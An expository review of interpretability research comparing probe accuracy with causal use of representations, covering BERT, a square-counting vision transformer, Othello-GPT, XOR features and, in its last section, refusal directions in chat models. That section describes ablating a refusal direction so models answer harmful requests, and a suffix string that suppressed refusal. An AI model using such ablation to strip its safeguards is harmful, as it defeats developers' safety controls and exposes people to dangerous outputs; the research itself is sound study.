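| Property | Probe accuracy (percent) | Most common label (percent) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (percent) | Word accuracy after random removal (percent) |
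|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Removing the information about the 12 coarse tags lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with fewer than 5 in the random control. When Elazar and colleagues added the correct tags back and retrained the prediction layer, accuracy recovered fully. As expected, in a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess hidden words, its accuracy fell more on conjunctions (from 78 to 4 percent) than on nouns (from 43 to 34 percent). It guessed "rotate"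 instead of "and" in one sentence, and "say" instead of "of" in another.

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the 87-point loss suggests. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Removing random directions did nearly as much damage, and when BERT had to guess hidden words, its accuracy was 4.67 percent after either procedure. The control therefore gives little support to Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical relations matter for word prediction.

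Phrase boundaries can be decoded with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, but deleting this information from BERT's final layer did not hurt its predictions when it could see the word. BERT may have used the information in earlier layers and no longer need it in the final one. When the word was hidden, deleting the information from some of the middle layers did hurt the predictions. The finding is therefore only that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries in its final layer when it can see the word.

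Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance. They report a rank correlation close to zero (printed as 8.5, evidently in percent), with a p-value of 0.87. This is weak evidence, because with six properties the correlation would have to reach almost 0.9 to be significant. The result also depends on comparing raw accuracies across tasks with very different baselines. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy but beats the constant guess by only 7 points. Subtracting the constant guess from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation with the loss in word prediction to 0.77. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear example is enough to show that a layer can contain decodable information that the model does not use there.

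The experiments on earlier layers hint at the opposite mismatch. For hidden words, deleting part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and in layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. Elazar and colleagues urge caution about interpreting such results causally, because their method removes only linearly decodable information and can also remove correlated properties. In some cases, a probe on a later layer recovered the deleted property.

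Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found a related gap during training. They followed 12 linguistic concepts through 19 checkpoints of two small open language models from the Pythia family. At each checkpoint they measured selectivity and how sensitive the model's prediction loss was to small changes along the directions the probe used. This sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. For several concepts it later fell while the probe's score held steady, so here too the score did not reflect a change in the model. Sensitivity is weaker evidence of use than a deletion experiment.

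### A network that counts squares

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with patching in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has a CLS token, which belongs to no part of the image and gathers information for the final answer. They fine-tuned a standard 12-layer model, ViT-B/32, to count black squares and rectangles on an empty background. They generated 100 images for each count from 1 to 10 and kept a quarter for testing. The fine-tuned model counted without error on both the training and the test images.

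Huang and Chang ran their patching experiments on pairs of images that differed in the number of objects. In the simplest pair, one image contains a square and a rectangle, and the other contains only the square, in the same place. They copied the square's activation at one layer from the first image into the second and let the model finish. When they did this in the middle layers, the model's answer changed from one to two, even though the patch replaced a square with the same square. The reverse patch changed it from two to one.

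They then trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token, with these results:

| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Early | Low | Changes it if the patch adds or removes an object |
| Object | Middle | Rising, but well short of precise | Changes it even if the object is in both images |
| Object | Final | Above 90 percent | None |
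| CLS | Middle | Above 90 percent | None |
| CLS | Final | Above 90 percent | Changes it |

A researcher who looked for the count wherever a probe exceeded 90 percent accuracy would pick the object tokens in the final layers, which have no influence, and miss the influential ones in the middle layers.

Huang and Chang offer a preliminary explanation of the pattern, based on how information moves between tokens. In the middle layers, attention moves information from the object tokens to the CLS token, so patching an object token still affects the answer. Patching the CLS token in these layers has no lasting effect because later layers keep adding to it. By the final layers, the object tokens contain the count, but the transfer has ended, so the count in them does not affect the answer.

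The architecture partly explains this for the last layer. If the classifier uses only the CLS token, the last layer's output at the other positions cannot affect the answer, however well a probe decodes it. Object tokens also lose their influence some layers earlier, which is more informative. By then the background tokens contain the count too, so attention may have spread it from the CLS token to the rest of the image, in which case the probe would be reading a copy of the result.

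Huang and Chang used only one trained network and toy images, and they confirmed the pattern on just 20 pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, report a similar mismatch in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two much larger models that both interpret and generate images. They gave the models written tasks, some of which called for spatial imagination. Weakening a single direction associated with image generation hurt the spatial tasks more than the logical ones, by 17 points in BAGEL and 8 in Janus-Pro. Probes could also decode spatial information from the pathway for image understanding, but no intervention there impaired spatial reasoning selectively. Removing the corresponding direction in that pathway caused broad damage, so these activations do affect performance, unlike the final object tokens in the counting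 model.

### Whether the probe looked for the wrong variable

Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. On this view, decodability is necessary for use but not sufficient. The object tokens in the middle layers don't clearly contradict this, because their probe scores were weak rather than at chance. The probe was also trained to predict the total count, which may not be what these tokens contribute.

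Each object token may hold a count of only some of the objects in the image, with attention later combining these partial counts into a total. If so, a probe for the total would do poorly on any single token, though a probe for the partial count could be perfect. Moving one token to another image would shift the answer by part of the difference between the two images' counts. Some of Huang and Chang's additional experiments fit this explanation. They took the rectangle's activation from an image with three objects and inserted it into an image with only the rectangle. The answer rose from one to two but never to three. When the source image had four objects, the rectangle's activation again raised the answer to two, and inserting one square's activation as well raised it to three in two of the layers. Adding a second square's activation never raised it to four. Huang and Chang did not train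 probes for partial counts, so this explanation remains a guess.

The two methods also tested different things. The probe had to distinguish ten counts across images with random layouts, using one randomly chosen object token per image. Patching used two images that were identical except for the missing objects. A probe trained only on such pairs might have distinguished them easily.

Information must be decodable, in a broad sense, for a network to use it. If swapping a token between two images reliably changes the answer, the later layers respond differently to the two activations, so the rest of the network is a decoder that can tell them apart. A linear probe may still fail to. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the network refuses when their signs differ. Refused requests have activations of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and answered ones have (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If all four are equally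 common, both classes average (0, 0), so a difference-of-means probe has no direction to use, even though the two coordinates determine every refusal.

So the counting experiment refutes the practical rule that researchers can dismiss an activation as unimportant when a probe scores low on it, though it doesn't refute the claim that a model can use only information that some decoder could extract. If a refusal probe stays near 60 percent accuracy at some layer, the model may still be computing something there that its refusals depend on, such as how dangerous a particular word is or what the user seems to want.

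### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests that use probes. The activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

Activations pass the information test if an ordinary probe trained on them has a sufficiently low loss on new examples. The loss gives a lower limit on how many bits the activations carry about the property. Harding sets no general threshold for success. She says that how strong the evidence must be to speak of a representation depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

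To test whether a model uses a property, the researcher changes the activation so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions. The output must then get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, if the property is whether a subject is singular or plural, the model should start to confuse "is" with "are". Switching from "is" to "was" would not count, because that changes tense, which is a different property.

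The misrepresentation test starts from a model's mistake. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, the researcher changes the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leaving everything else unchanged. If the explanation is right, BERT should become more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

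Part of speech in BERT's final layer easily meets the first condition, and there is good evidence that it meets the second. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more damage than the random control, and the damage mostly affected function words, as expected. Harding treats the random control as a rough check that other properties survive the deletion. A stricter check would probe for those properties before and after the deletion. Elazar and colleagues did not test for misrepresentation. Phrase boundaries fail the second condition at that layer, so on Harding's account BERT does not represent them there for the purpose of predicting visible words.

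Philosophers disagree about whether the missing test matters. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts a nearly identical condition for information and a related one for use, but leaves out misrepresentation. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a success or failure by itself, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. It also favours an account that does not depend on a particular task. Harding's criteria are task-dependent, which makes them easier to apply in experiments but means that a layer can represent phrase boundaries for one task and not for another.

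In the counting model, the CLS token meets the first two conditions in the final layers but only the first in the middle layers. The object tokens in the final layers also meet only the first. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several fields, describes the same situation in the brain. If a brain area contains easily decodable information but cannot pass it on, that information plays no role in behaviour, and the paper expresses doubt that it should be called a representation.

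The object tokens in the middle layers are harder to classify. Patching them changes the count in the expected direction, but a patch replaces the whole activation, so the effect could come from other information in the token. If the tokens hold partial tallies, Harding's criteria might show that they represent those tallies and not the total.

Misrepresentation is difficult to test in this model because it makes no mistakes on its test images. Patching does make it answer "two" when there is only one object, but the researcher introduced that error, and undoing the patch trivially corrects it. A proper test would need images that the model miscounts without any intervention, perhaps because the shapes are unfamiliar, and a way to correct its internal tally without changing anything else.

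## Othello-GPT and whether a concept should be linearly decodable

The counting experiment left open whether the probe had failed because it was trained to find the wrong variable. Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts Othello moves, provides a clearer case. Linear probes for the colour of each disc never exceeded 80 percent accuracy, but those for which player owned each disc reached 99.6 percent on the same network.

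### Black, white or empty

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the enclosed discs change colour, and this can happen to the same disc many times. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares where players can place discs, and it received no information about the board, the colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible first moves and removed every training game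 that began with it.

They then trained probes on the model's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later probed the same model and also labelled each square as mine, yours or empty.

| Study | Probe | Labels | Network | Accuracy, worst to best layer (percent) |
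|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | Untrained | 71.1 to 73.3 |
| | Linear | Black, white, empty | Trained on championship games | 75.7 to 76.4 |
| | Linear | Black, white, empty | Trained on random games | 76.9 to 79.6 |
| | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | Untrained | 73.6 to 74.6 |
| | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | Trained on championship games | 87.2 to 90.6 |
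| | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | Trained on random games | 88.7 to 98.3 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | Trained on random games | 62.2 to 75.0 |
| | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | Trained on random games | 63.4 to 98.7 |
| | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Trained on random games | 90.9 to 99.6 |

Always guessing "empty" gives an accuracy of about 53 percent, so all the probes in Li and colleagues' experiments detected something. But training the network improved the best linear score by only about six points, and they concluded that the model does not represent the board in a simple linear form. A 70 percent rule would have led to the opposite conclusion. By that rule, the trained network represents the colour of every disc linearly, and so does a network with random weights. (Nanda and colleagues report only 34 to 37 percent for a linear probe on an untrained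 network. That is worse than the constant guess, so their baseline probe was probably weaker than it needed to be.)

The first linear probes may have learned almost nothing about colour. About 53 percent of squares are empty, so a probe that detected every empty square and guessed at random between black and white on the rest would be right 76.5 percent of the time, which is close to what the linear probes scored. Occupied squares are easy to detect because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 percent accuracy after only the first layer's attention heads.

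### Mine, yours or empty

Nanda and colleagues labelled discs relative to the player whose turn it was. On black's turns, black discs were "mine" and white discs were "yours", and on white's turns it was the other way round. Changing the labels in this way was enough for a linear probe to decode the board almost perfectly.

If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's is −1, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add two coordinates but can't multiply them. A nonlinear probe can approximate the product, which explains its high score on the original black/white labels. The linear probes failed because the data mixed both players' turns. If Li and colleagues had trained and tested them only on black's turns, "mine" would always have meant black, and the probes would have succeeded.

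The new labels also suit the model's task better. Whether a move is legal depends on the positions of the player's own discs and the opponent's, and the rule is the same for both colours. Some of the model's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so each head switches between odd-numbered and even-numbered moves every turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes succeed with the relative labels, even in a single-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several language models without supervision linking moves to the board, and reports up to 99 percent accuracy in matching moves to squares.

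Both teams also tested whether the model uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in several successive layers until the nonlinear probe classified, for example, a white disc as black. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N most likely predictions and counted the wrong and missing moves. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the model's original predictions. The method worked just as well for boards that can't arise in legal play, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

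Nanda and colleagues edited the model's internal board state using only vector addition. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the linear probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. The directions that decode the board therefore also control the model's moves, although intervening at too few layers had little effect.

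Even here, the probe's accuracy doesn't fully describe how the model works. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may use simpler rules once few squares are left. The model still uses its board representation at that stage, since the same intervention reduced errors in late positions from 1.99 to 0.11.

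They warn more generally, based on this case, that researchers tend to project their own preconceptions onto a model. Their example is a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity, linearly. A similar problem can arise with a chat model. If half of a set of questions ask whether a claim is true and half ask whether it is false, the label "the model will answer yes" is the product of the claim's truth and the question's wording. A linear probe for "yes" might fail at a layer where a linear probe for truth would succeed.

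### Why a behaviour might be linear

Attention heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so each MLP neuron and each coordinate of a head's queries, keys and values starts as a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates. If a feature lies along a direction, these components can use it immediately. If the network stores it in a more complicated form, some layer first has to convert it. Nanda and colleagues give this as a possible reason why linear features emerge, but leave a full explanation to future work. This is a reason to expect training to favour linear features, but it doesn't rule out nonlinear ones.

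At the last layer, there is a much stronger argument. To choose the next word, the model gives each word t in its vocabulary the score u_t·h, where u_t is a fixed vector for that word. Suppose every refusal begins with "I", as in "I cannot", and every answer begins with "Sure". Then

log [P("I") / P("Sure")] = (u_I − u_Sure)·h

The right-hand side is a linear probe with w = u_I − u_Sure and b = 0, and it needs no training to predict which of the two words is more likely. (Llama models first divide h by its length and multiply each coordinate by a fixed weight, but the boundary stays flat.) This also holds for a network with random weights, so near-perfect accuracy for the first word at the last layer is a consequence of the architecture. A probe that succeeds many layers earlier, or that predicts refusals beginning with an unusual word, would be more informative.

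In real replies, a model can begin a refusal with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", and can also begin a helpful answer with "I". Whether the most likely opening belongs to a refusal then depends on several comparisons between words, so the boundary consists of several flat pieces rather than one.

Chat models also usually pick each word at random according to its probability, which limits how accurate any probe can be. Suppose the model refuses half of the requests with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3. Even a probe that recovered these probabilities exactly would predict only 70 percent of the outcomes correctly, so 70 percent would be the highest accuracy any probe could expect. A researcher can check for this by sending each request many times and training the probe on how often the model refuses.

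In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) offer evidence that linear separability does increase towards the end of the network. They collected activations from 11 language models on the abstracts of scientific papers in six fields, and trained a linear classifier for each of the 15 pairs of fields. Most pairs became perfectly separable in the later layers, though computer science and electrical engineering usually did not. Their explanation, like the one above, is that the final activations have to support a linear choice of words.

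Some of this separability could arise by chance in a high-dimensional space. Saglam and colleagues left out fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts to guard against this, but by Cover's count that cutoff is rather low for activations with 4,096 dimensions. Hiding the rarer words in the abstracts gives better evidence, because the effect differed between pairs of fields in a way that chance alone would not produce. Computer science and electrical engineering became inseparable almost at once, but most other pairs stayed highly separable until the masking level reached 50 to 60 percent.

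They also compared identical questions with and without a one-sentence instruction to reason step by step. The two sets were even easier to separate than the scientific fields. This proves little by itself, because a probe could simply detect the instruction's 15 or so tokens. But when they added the difference between the two average activations at the last token, the model began to reason step by step without the instruction, so the direction was sufficient to produce the behaviour.

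### Why it might not be

A concept can need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such concepts with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and examined the activations each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle.

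A circle of days is a single two-dimensional feature, even though it can be described by a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, and dog breeds, of which only one applies at a time, are an example of parts that are never active together. A circle of days meets neither condition, because each coordinate limits what the other can be and both are usually active. Engels and colleagues stress that a circle is still linear in the sense that it lies within a flat plane, but it is not one-dimensional.

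A linear probe's accuracy on the same circle depends on the label. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a straight line can separate any group of neighbouring days from the rest, so a probe can decode "weekend" perfectly. No line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because Tuesday and Thursday fall between them. The best line gets five of the seven days right, for instance by grouping Monday to Friday together, which misclassifies Tuesday and Thursday. That is 71 percent accuracy if all days are equally common, compared with 57 percent for always answering no. The probe would pass a 70 percent rule even though no direction in the plane corresponds to the concept. In a real model, it might do better by using dimensions outside the plane.

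Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) reached a different view of how the closely related Llama-3.1-8B does the addition. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

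They tested this by patching activations between sums and calendar questions. When they inserted the part of the activation that holds the result of "6+8=" into a question about months at layer 18, the model tended to answer "February". Patching from a question about months into a sum made the model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and never made it output a month. Patching also produced different numbers for 9 and 21, though both lead to September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a position on a 12-month circle.

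The month circle is nevertheless easy to decode. Feucht and colleagues found it at the word "August" throughout the network, but at the last token, where the addition happens, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. A probe at "August" would therefore detect a real structure, but the model does not compute the answer by rotating along it. The model holds the sum on several smaller circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, so the representation is still not one-dimensional. Steering these circles changed the answers to calendar questions, but only when the intervention was strong. About 0.2 percent of the neurons in layer 18's MLP (28 neurons) do most of the addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent.

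Refusal could also be hard to detect with a linear probe for reasons unrelated to circles, such as having several causes. A model may refuse one request because it is dangerous, another because it asks for someone's private data, and a third because the model can't open a link. If each cause has its own direction, a probe can still detect refusal by adding the directions together, provided that its training data includes all the causes. But suppose a researcher finds a direction that detects only dangerous requests, which make up 40 percent of the refusals. Even if it detects them perfectly and never raises a false alarm, its accuracy on balanced data is (40 + 100)/2 = 70 percent. A probe that weakly detects every kind of refusal could get the same score, so the score alone doesn't show which kind of probe the researcher has found.

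A probe can also fail because it is applied too early, since some behaviours are determined only over many tokens. Suppose a model reasons before it replies and refuses certain requests only if its reasoning mentions a particular risk, which it does half the time at random. No probe on the request alone could predict these refusals better than chance, because they depend on text the model has not yet generated. A probe on the finished reasoning might predict them almost perfectly.

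### Exclusive-or features

The exclusive-or of two features is true if exactly one of them is true. Black and white discs already provided an example, since a disc is white if exactly one of "mine" and "black's turn" is true. With +1 for true and −1 for false, an exclusive-or is true when two coordinates h₁ and h₂ have different signs, like the refusals in the earlier example that defeated a difference-of-means probe. No other line can separate them either, because a linear probe would need a positive score for (1, −1) and (−1, 1):

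w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b > 0

Suppose a concept is true when exactly one of two features is true, with each feature coded as 1 for true and −1 for false. A linear probe computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and predicts "true" when the score is positive. To classify every case correctly, it would need a positive score for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and adding those two conditions gives b > 0. It would also need a negative score for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which gives b < 0, so no such probe exists. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, for example by predicting "true" whenever at least one feature is true. If all four are equally common, its accuracy is 75 percent.

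The interpretability researcher Sam Marks expected language models to have the same limitation. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that models which represent two features linearly often represent their exclusive-or linearly too, and Marks set out to refute this in the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. He gave LLaMA-2-13B statements such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States", each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". He trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop and tested them on a fifth of the statements.

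One probe had to detect whether a statement met exactly one of two conditions, beginning with "Alice" or containing "not". A model has no obvious need for this combination. Yet in every case Marks tried, including pairs of unrelated words added to random text, he found a linear probe that detected the exclusive-or with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. He concluded that Shah had been right.

A network can make the exclusive-or linearly decodable by using a third dimension. If h₃ is the product of h₁ and h₂, the exclusive-or is true exactly when h₃ is negative, so a probe only has to read that coordinate. The four combinations form the corners of a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can separate them into any two groups. It is less obvious why a model would compute so many products.

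The commenter Hoagy suggested that they are a side effect of interference. If the same attention heads help to compute features A and B, the model may write A slightly differently when B is also present. That systematic difference marks the cases where both are true. With 0 for false and 1 for true,

A xor B = A + B − 2(A and B)

so a probe that can detect "A and B" as well as the two features can also detect their exclusive-or. Fabien Roger ran a small test with artificial data and random networks. He found that exclusive-ors became decodable if the inputs contained many copies of each feature, but not otherwise. Marks put most weight on a similar idea, in which a probe combines weak signals from many useful features that happen to correlate with "A and B".

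Gwern Branwen proposed instead that early layers compute many combinations in case a later layer needs them. If so, these combinations should be rarer in compressed models. Shah thought both explanations were partly true. He pointed out that combining a feature for "not" with other features could be useful, because negation reverses a statement's truth.

Marks also shuffled LLaMA's weights and trained the probes again. They could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the probe for the exclusive-or no longer beat 75 percent. This makes it unlikely that high-dimensional geometry alone produced the original result. It is unclear how general the result is. One commenter combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in another model and got more than 90 percent for each feature but at most 75 percent for the exclusive-or. Another reported that Pythia-70m, a very small model, beat 75 percent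 only in its last layer at one point in training. Othello-GPT looks like another exception. Its alternating attention heads imply that it has information about whose turn it is, and it represents "mine" and "yours" linearly, but the linear probes for black and white were little better than random guessing at telling the two colours apart.

A 70 percent threshold is too low to show that a model represents the exclusive-or of two features, because a linear probe can reach 75 percent using the two original features alone. A probe that scores 72 percent on an exclusive-or label may therefore have found no representation of the combination.

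A higher accuracy threshold doesn't solve the problem either. A model with 1,000 linear features has 499,500 pairs, and if most of their exclusive-ors are decodable, probes can score close to 100 percent on many properties the model may never use. Marks says he would normally reserve "linearly represents" for features the model uses, but he dropped this requirement for the post. He reports no interventions on the exclusive-or directions, so their causal role is unknown.

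Such directions can also make a probe fail on new data. Suppose a researcher trains a refusal probe only on English prompts. On those prompts, the label "the model will refuse" is identical to the label "either the model will refuse or the prompt is not in English, but not both". If the model has a direction for each, a difference-of-means probe will use both. On French prompts the two labels are opposite, so if the two directions carry equally strong signals, they cancel out and the probe's accuracy falls to 50 percent.

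If the exclusive-or signal is only half as strong, it contributes a quarter as much to the score, because its size affects both the probe's weight and the activation. The score then shrinks from 1.25 to 0.75 units when the language changes, but its sign stays correct. Shah made a similar point in his reply. Marks's visualisations fit it, because the simple features were among the main sources of variation in LLaMA's activations, while the exclusive-or appeared only in weaker components. Marks's probe for whether a statement was true worked well on "Bob:" statements after training only on "Alice:" statements, but did much worse on statements with "not" after training only on statements without it.

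## Refusal as a direction that predicts and controls behaviour

Marks's probes could read exclusive-or directions almost perfectly, but he did not test whether the model uses them. Researchers have run such tests for refusal on many models. The best-known result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in each of 13 chat models that controls refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later researchers agree that such directions affect refusal but dispute that there is only one. One group also found a layer where a probe detects harmful requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction there changes very little.

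### One direction in each of 13 models

Arditi and colleagues studied models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the user's text in a chat prompt. These tokens are the same for every request, so differences between their activations come mainly from information that attention has moved from the instruction. The team computed a difference of means at each of these positions in every layer, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidate directions.

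Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate direction that worked best under intervention. Using 32 more instructions of each kind, they measured how well each candidate suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added. They also required that it otherwise change the model's behaviour as little as possible. They did not select for accuracy in classifying new requests, as a researcher looking for the best probe would, so the result doesn't show what probe accuracy, 70 percent or any other, goes with a causal effect.

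Arditi and colleagues tested whether the chosen direction was necessary for refusal by ablating it at every layer and token position while the models replied to 100 new harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Ablation sharply reduced refusals, and a separate safety classifier judged many of the replies unsafe. The team needed the classifier because they counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so gibberish would have counted as an answer. They then tested whether the direction was sufficient by adding the vector for that direction at one layer while the models replied to 100 new harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

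There is little sign that the ablation stopped refusals by damaging the model in general. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, without the direction and 79.9 percent with it. Its scores on tests of science and school mathematics changed by less than half a point. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Llama 3 70B dropped from 61.8 to 59.5 percent. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

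They also found some evidence that the direction follows the model's behaviour and not just the topic of the request. In the smallest Qwen model, they compared harmful instructions with and without an added string of text that made the model comply. With the string, the activations aligned with the direction about as weakly as those of harmless instructions, although the harmful request was still in the prompt. Random strings of the same length left the alignment high. They tested only one such string, on one model.

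Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say it remains unclear what the direction represents. They computed it from harmful and harmless instructions, so it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In the Llama 2 models, removing the direction prevented far fewer refusals when the input included the default system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that precedes the conversation. With that prompt, those models can apparently still refuse without the direction.

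### More than one direction

A direction can be necessary and sufficient for refusal without being the only such direction. Suppose a network's activation is (1, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones, and the network refuses if the two coordinates add to more than 1. Removing the first coordinate from a harmful request's activation leaves a sum of 1, so the network answers. Adding 2 to the first coordinate for a harmless request makes the network refuse. The second coordinate passes the same two tests, and so does every direction between the two axes. Removing a direction at an angle θ from the first axis leaves a sum of 1 − sin 2θ for harmful requests, which is never more than 1 when θ is between 0 and 90 degrees.

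Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found regions of this kind in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They computed the difference of means as a baseline, then used gradient descent to search for other directions that induce refusal when added and prevent it when ablated, while leaving replies to harmless requests unchanged. Then they searched for whole cones of such directions, which consist of all combinations

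r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero

where the vectors b are perpendicular to each other. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each one. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

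A cone is weak evidence that a model has several refusal mechanisms. The network with two coordinates has a two-dimensional cone, but its output depends only on the sum of those coordinates, which is a single direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also tested whether the directions are independent. They first found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means. Removing one of two perpendicular directions can't change the component along the other at the same point in the network. It can still change it later, because later layers compute their output from the altered activations. This is what happened: ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. The team then proposed a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ satisfy it if, at every layer,

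cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ)

where x is the normal activation and "x without μ" is the activation at that layer when the researcher ablates μ throughout the network. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

They penalised violations of this condition during the search and found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference of means and of each other. Each prevented more refusals than a random vector, though the effect tended to shrink with each new direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together prevented more refusals than ablating the difference of means alone. Combining differences of means from several layers did not produce such a gain.

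This is better evidence than the cones are that refusal has several components. These components may still contribute to one decision, as the two coordinates do in the example. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all their directions on the same target replies, generated with the difference-of-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Their results are compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that intervening on one direction is enough to control refusal, but contradict the stronger reading that the model represents refusal along that direction alone.

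The optimised directions also had fewer side effects. Ablating the difference of means lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA from 61.1 to 52.8 percent, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. The difference of means therefore seems to include information that the model uses for other purposes and that researchers don't have to remove to prevent refusals.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

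Chat models also refuse requests for reasons other than danger, such as a question being too vague. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-of-means direction for each of eleven categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six categories covered safety, content policy and professional advice. The other five covered abilities the model lacks, questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

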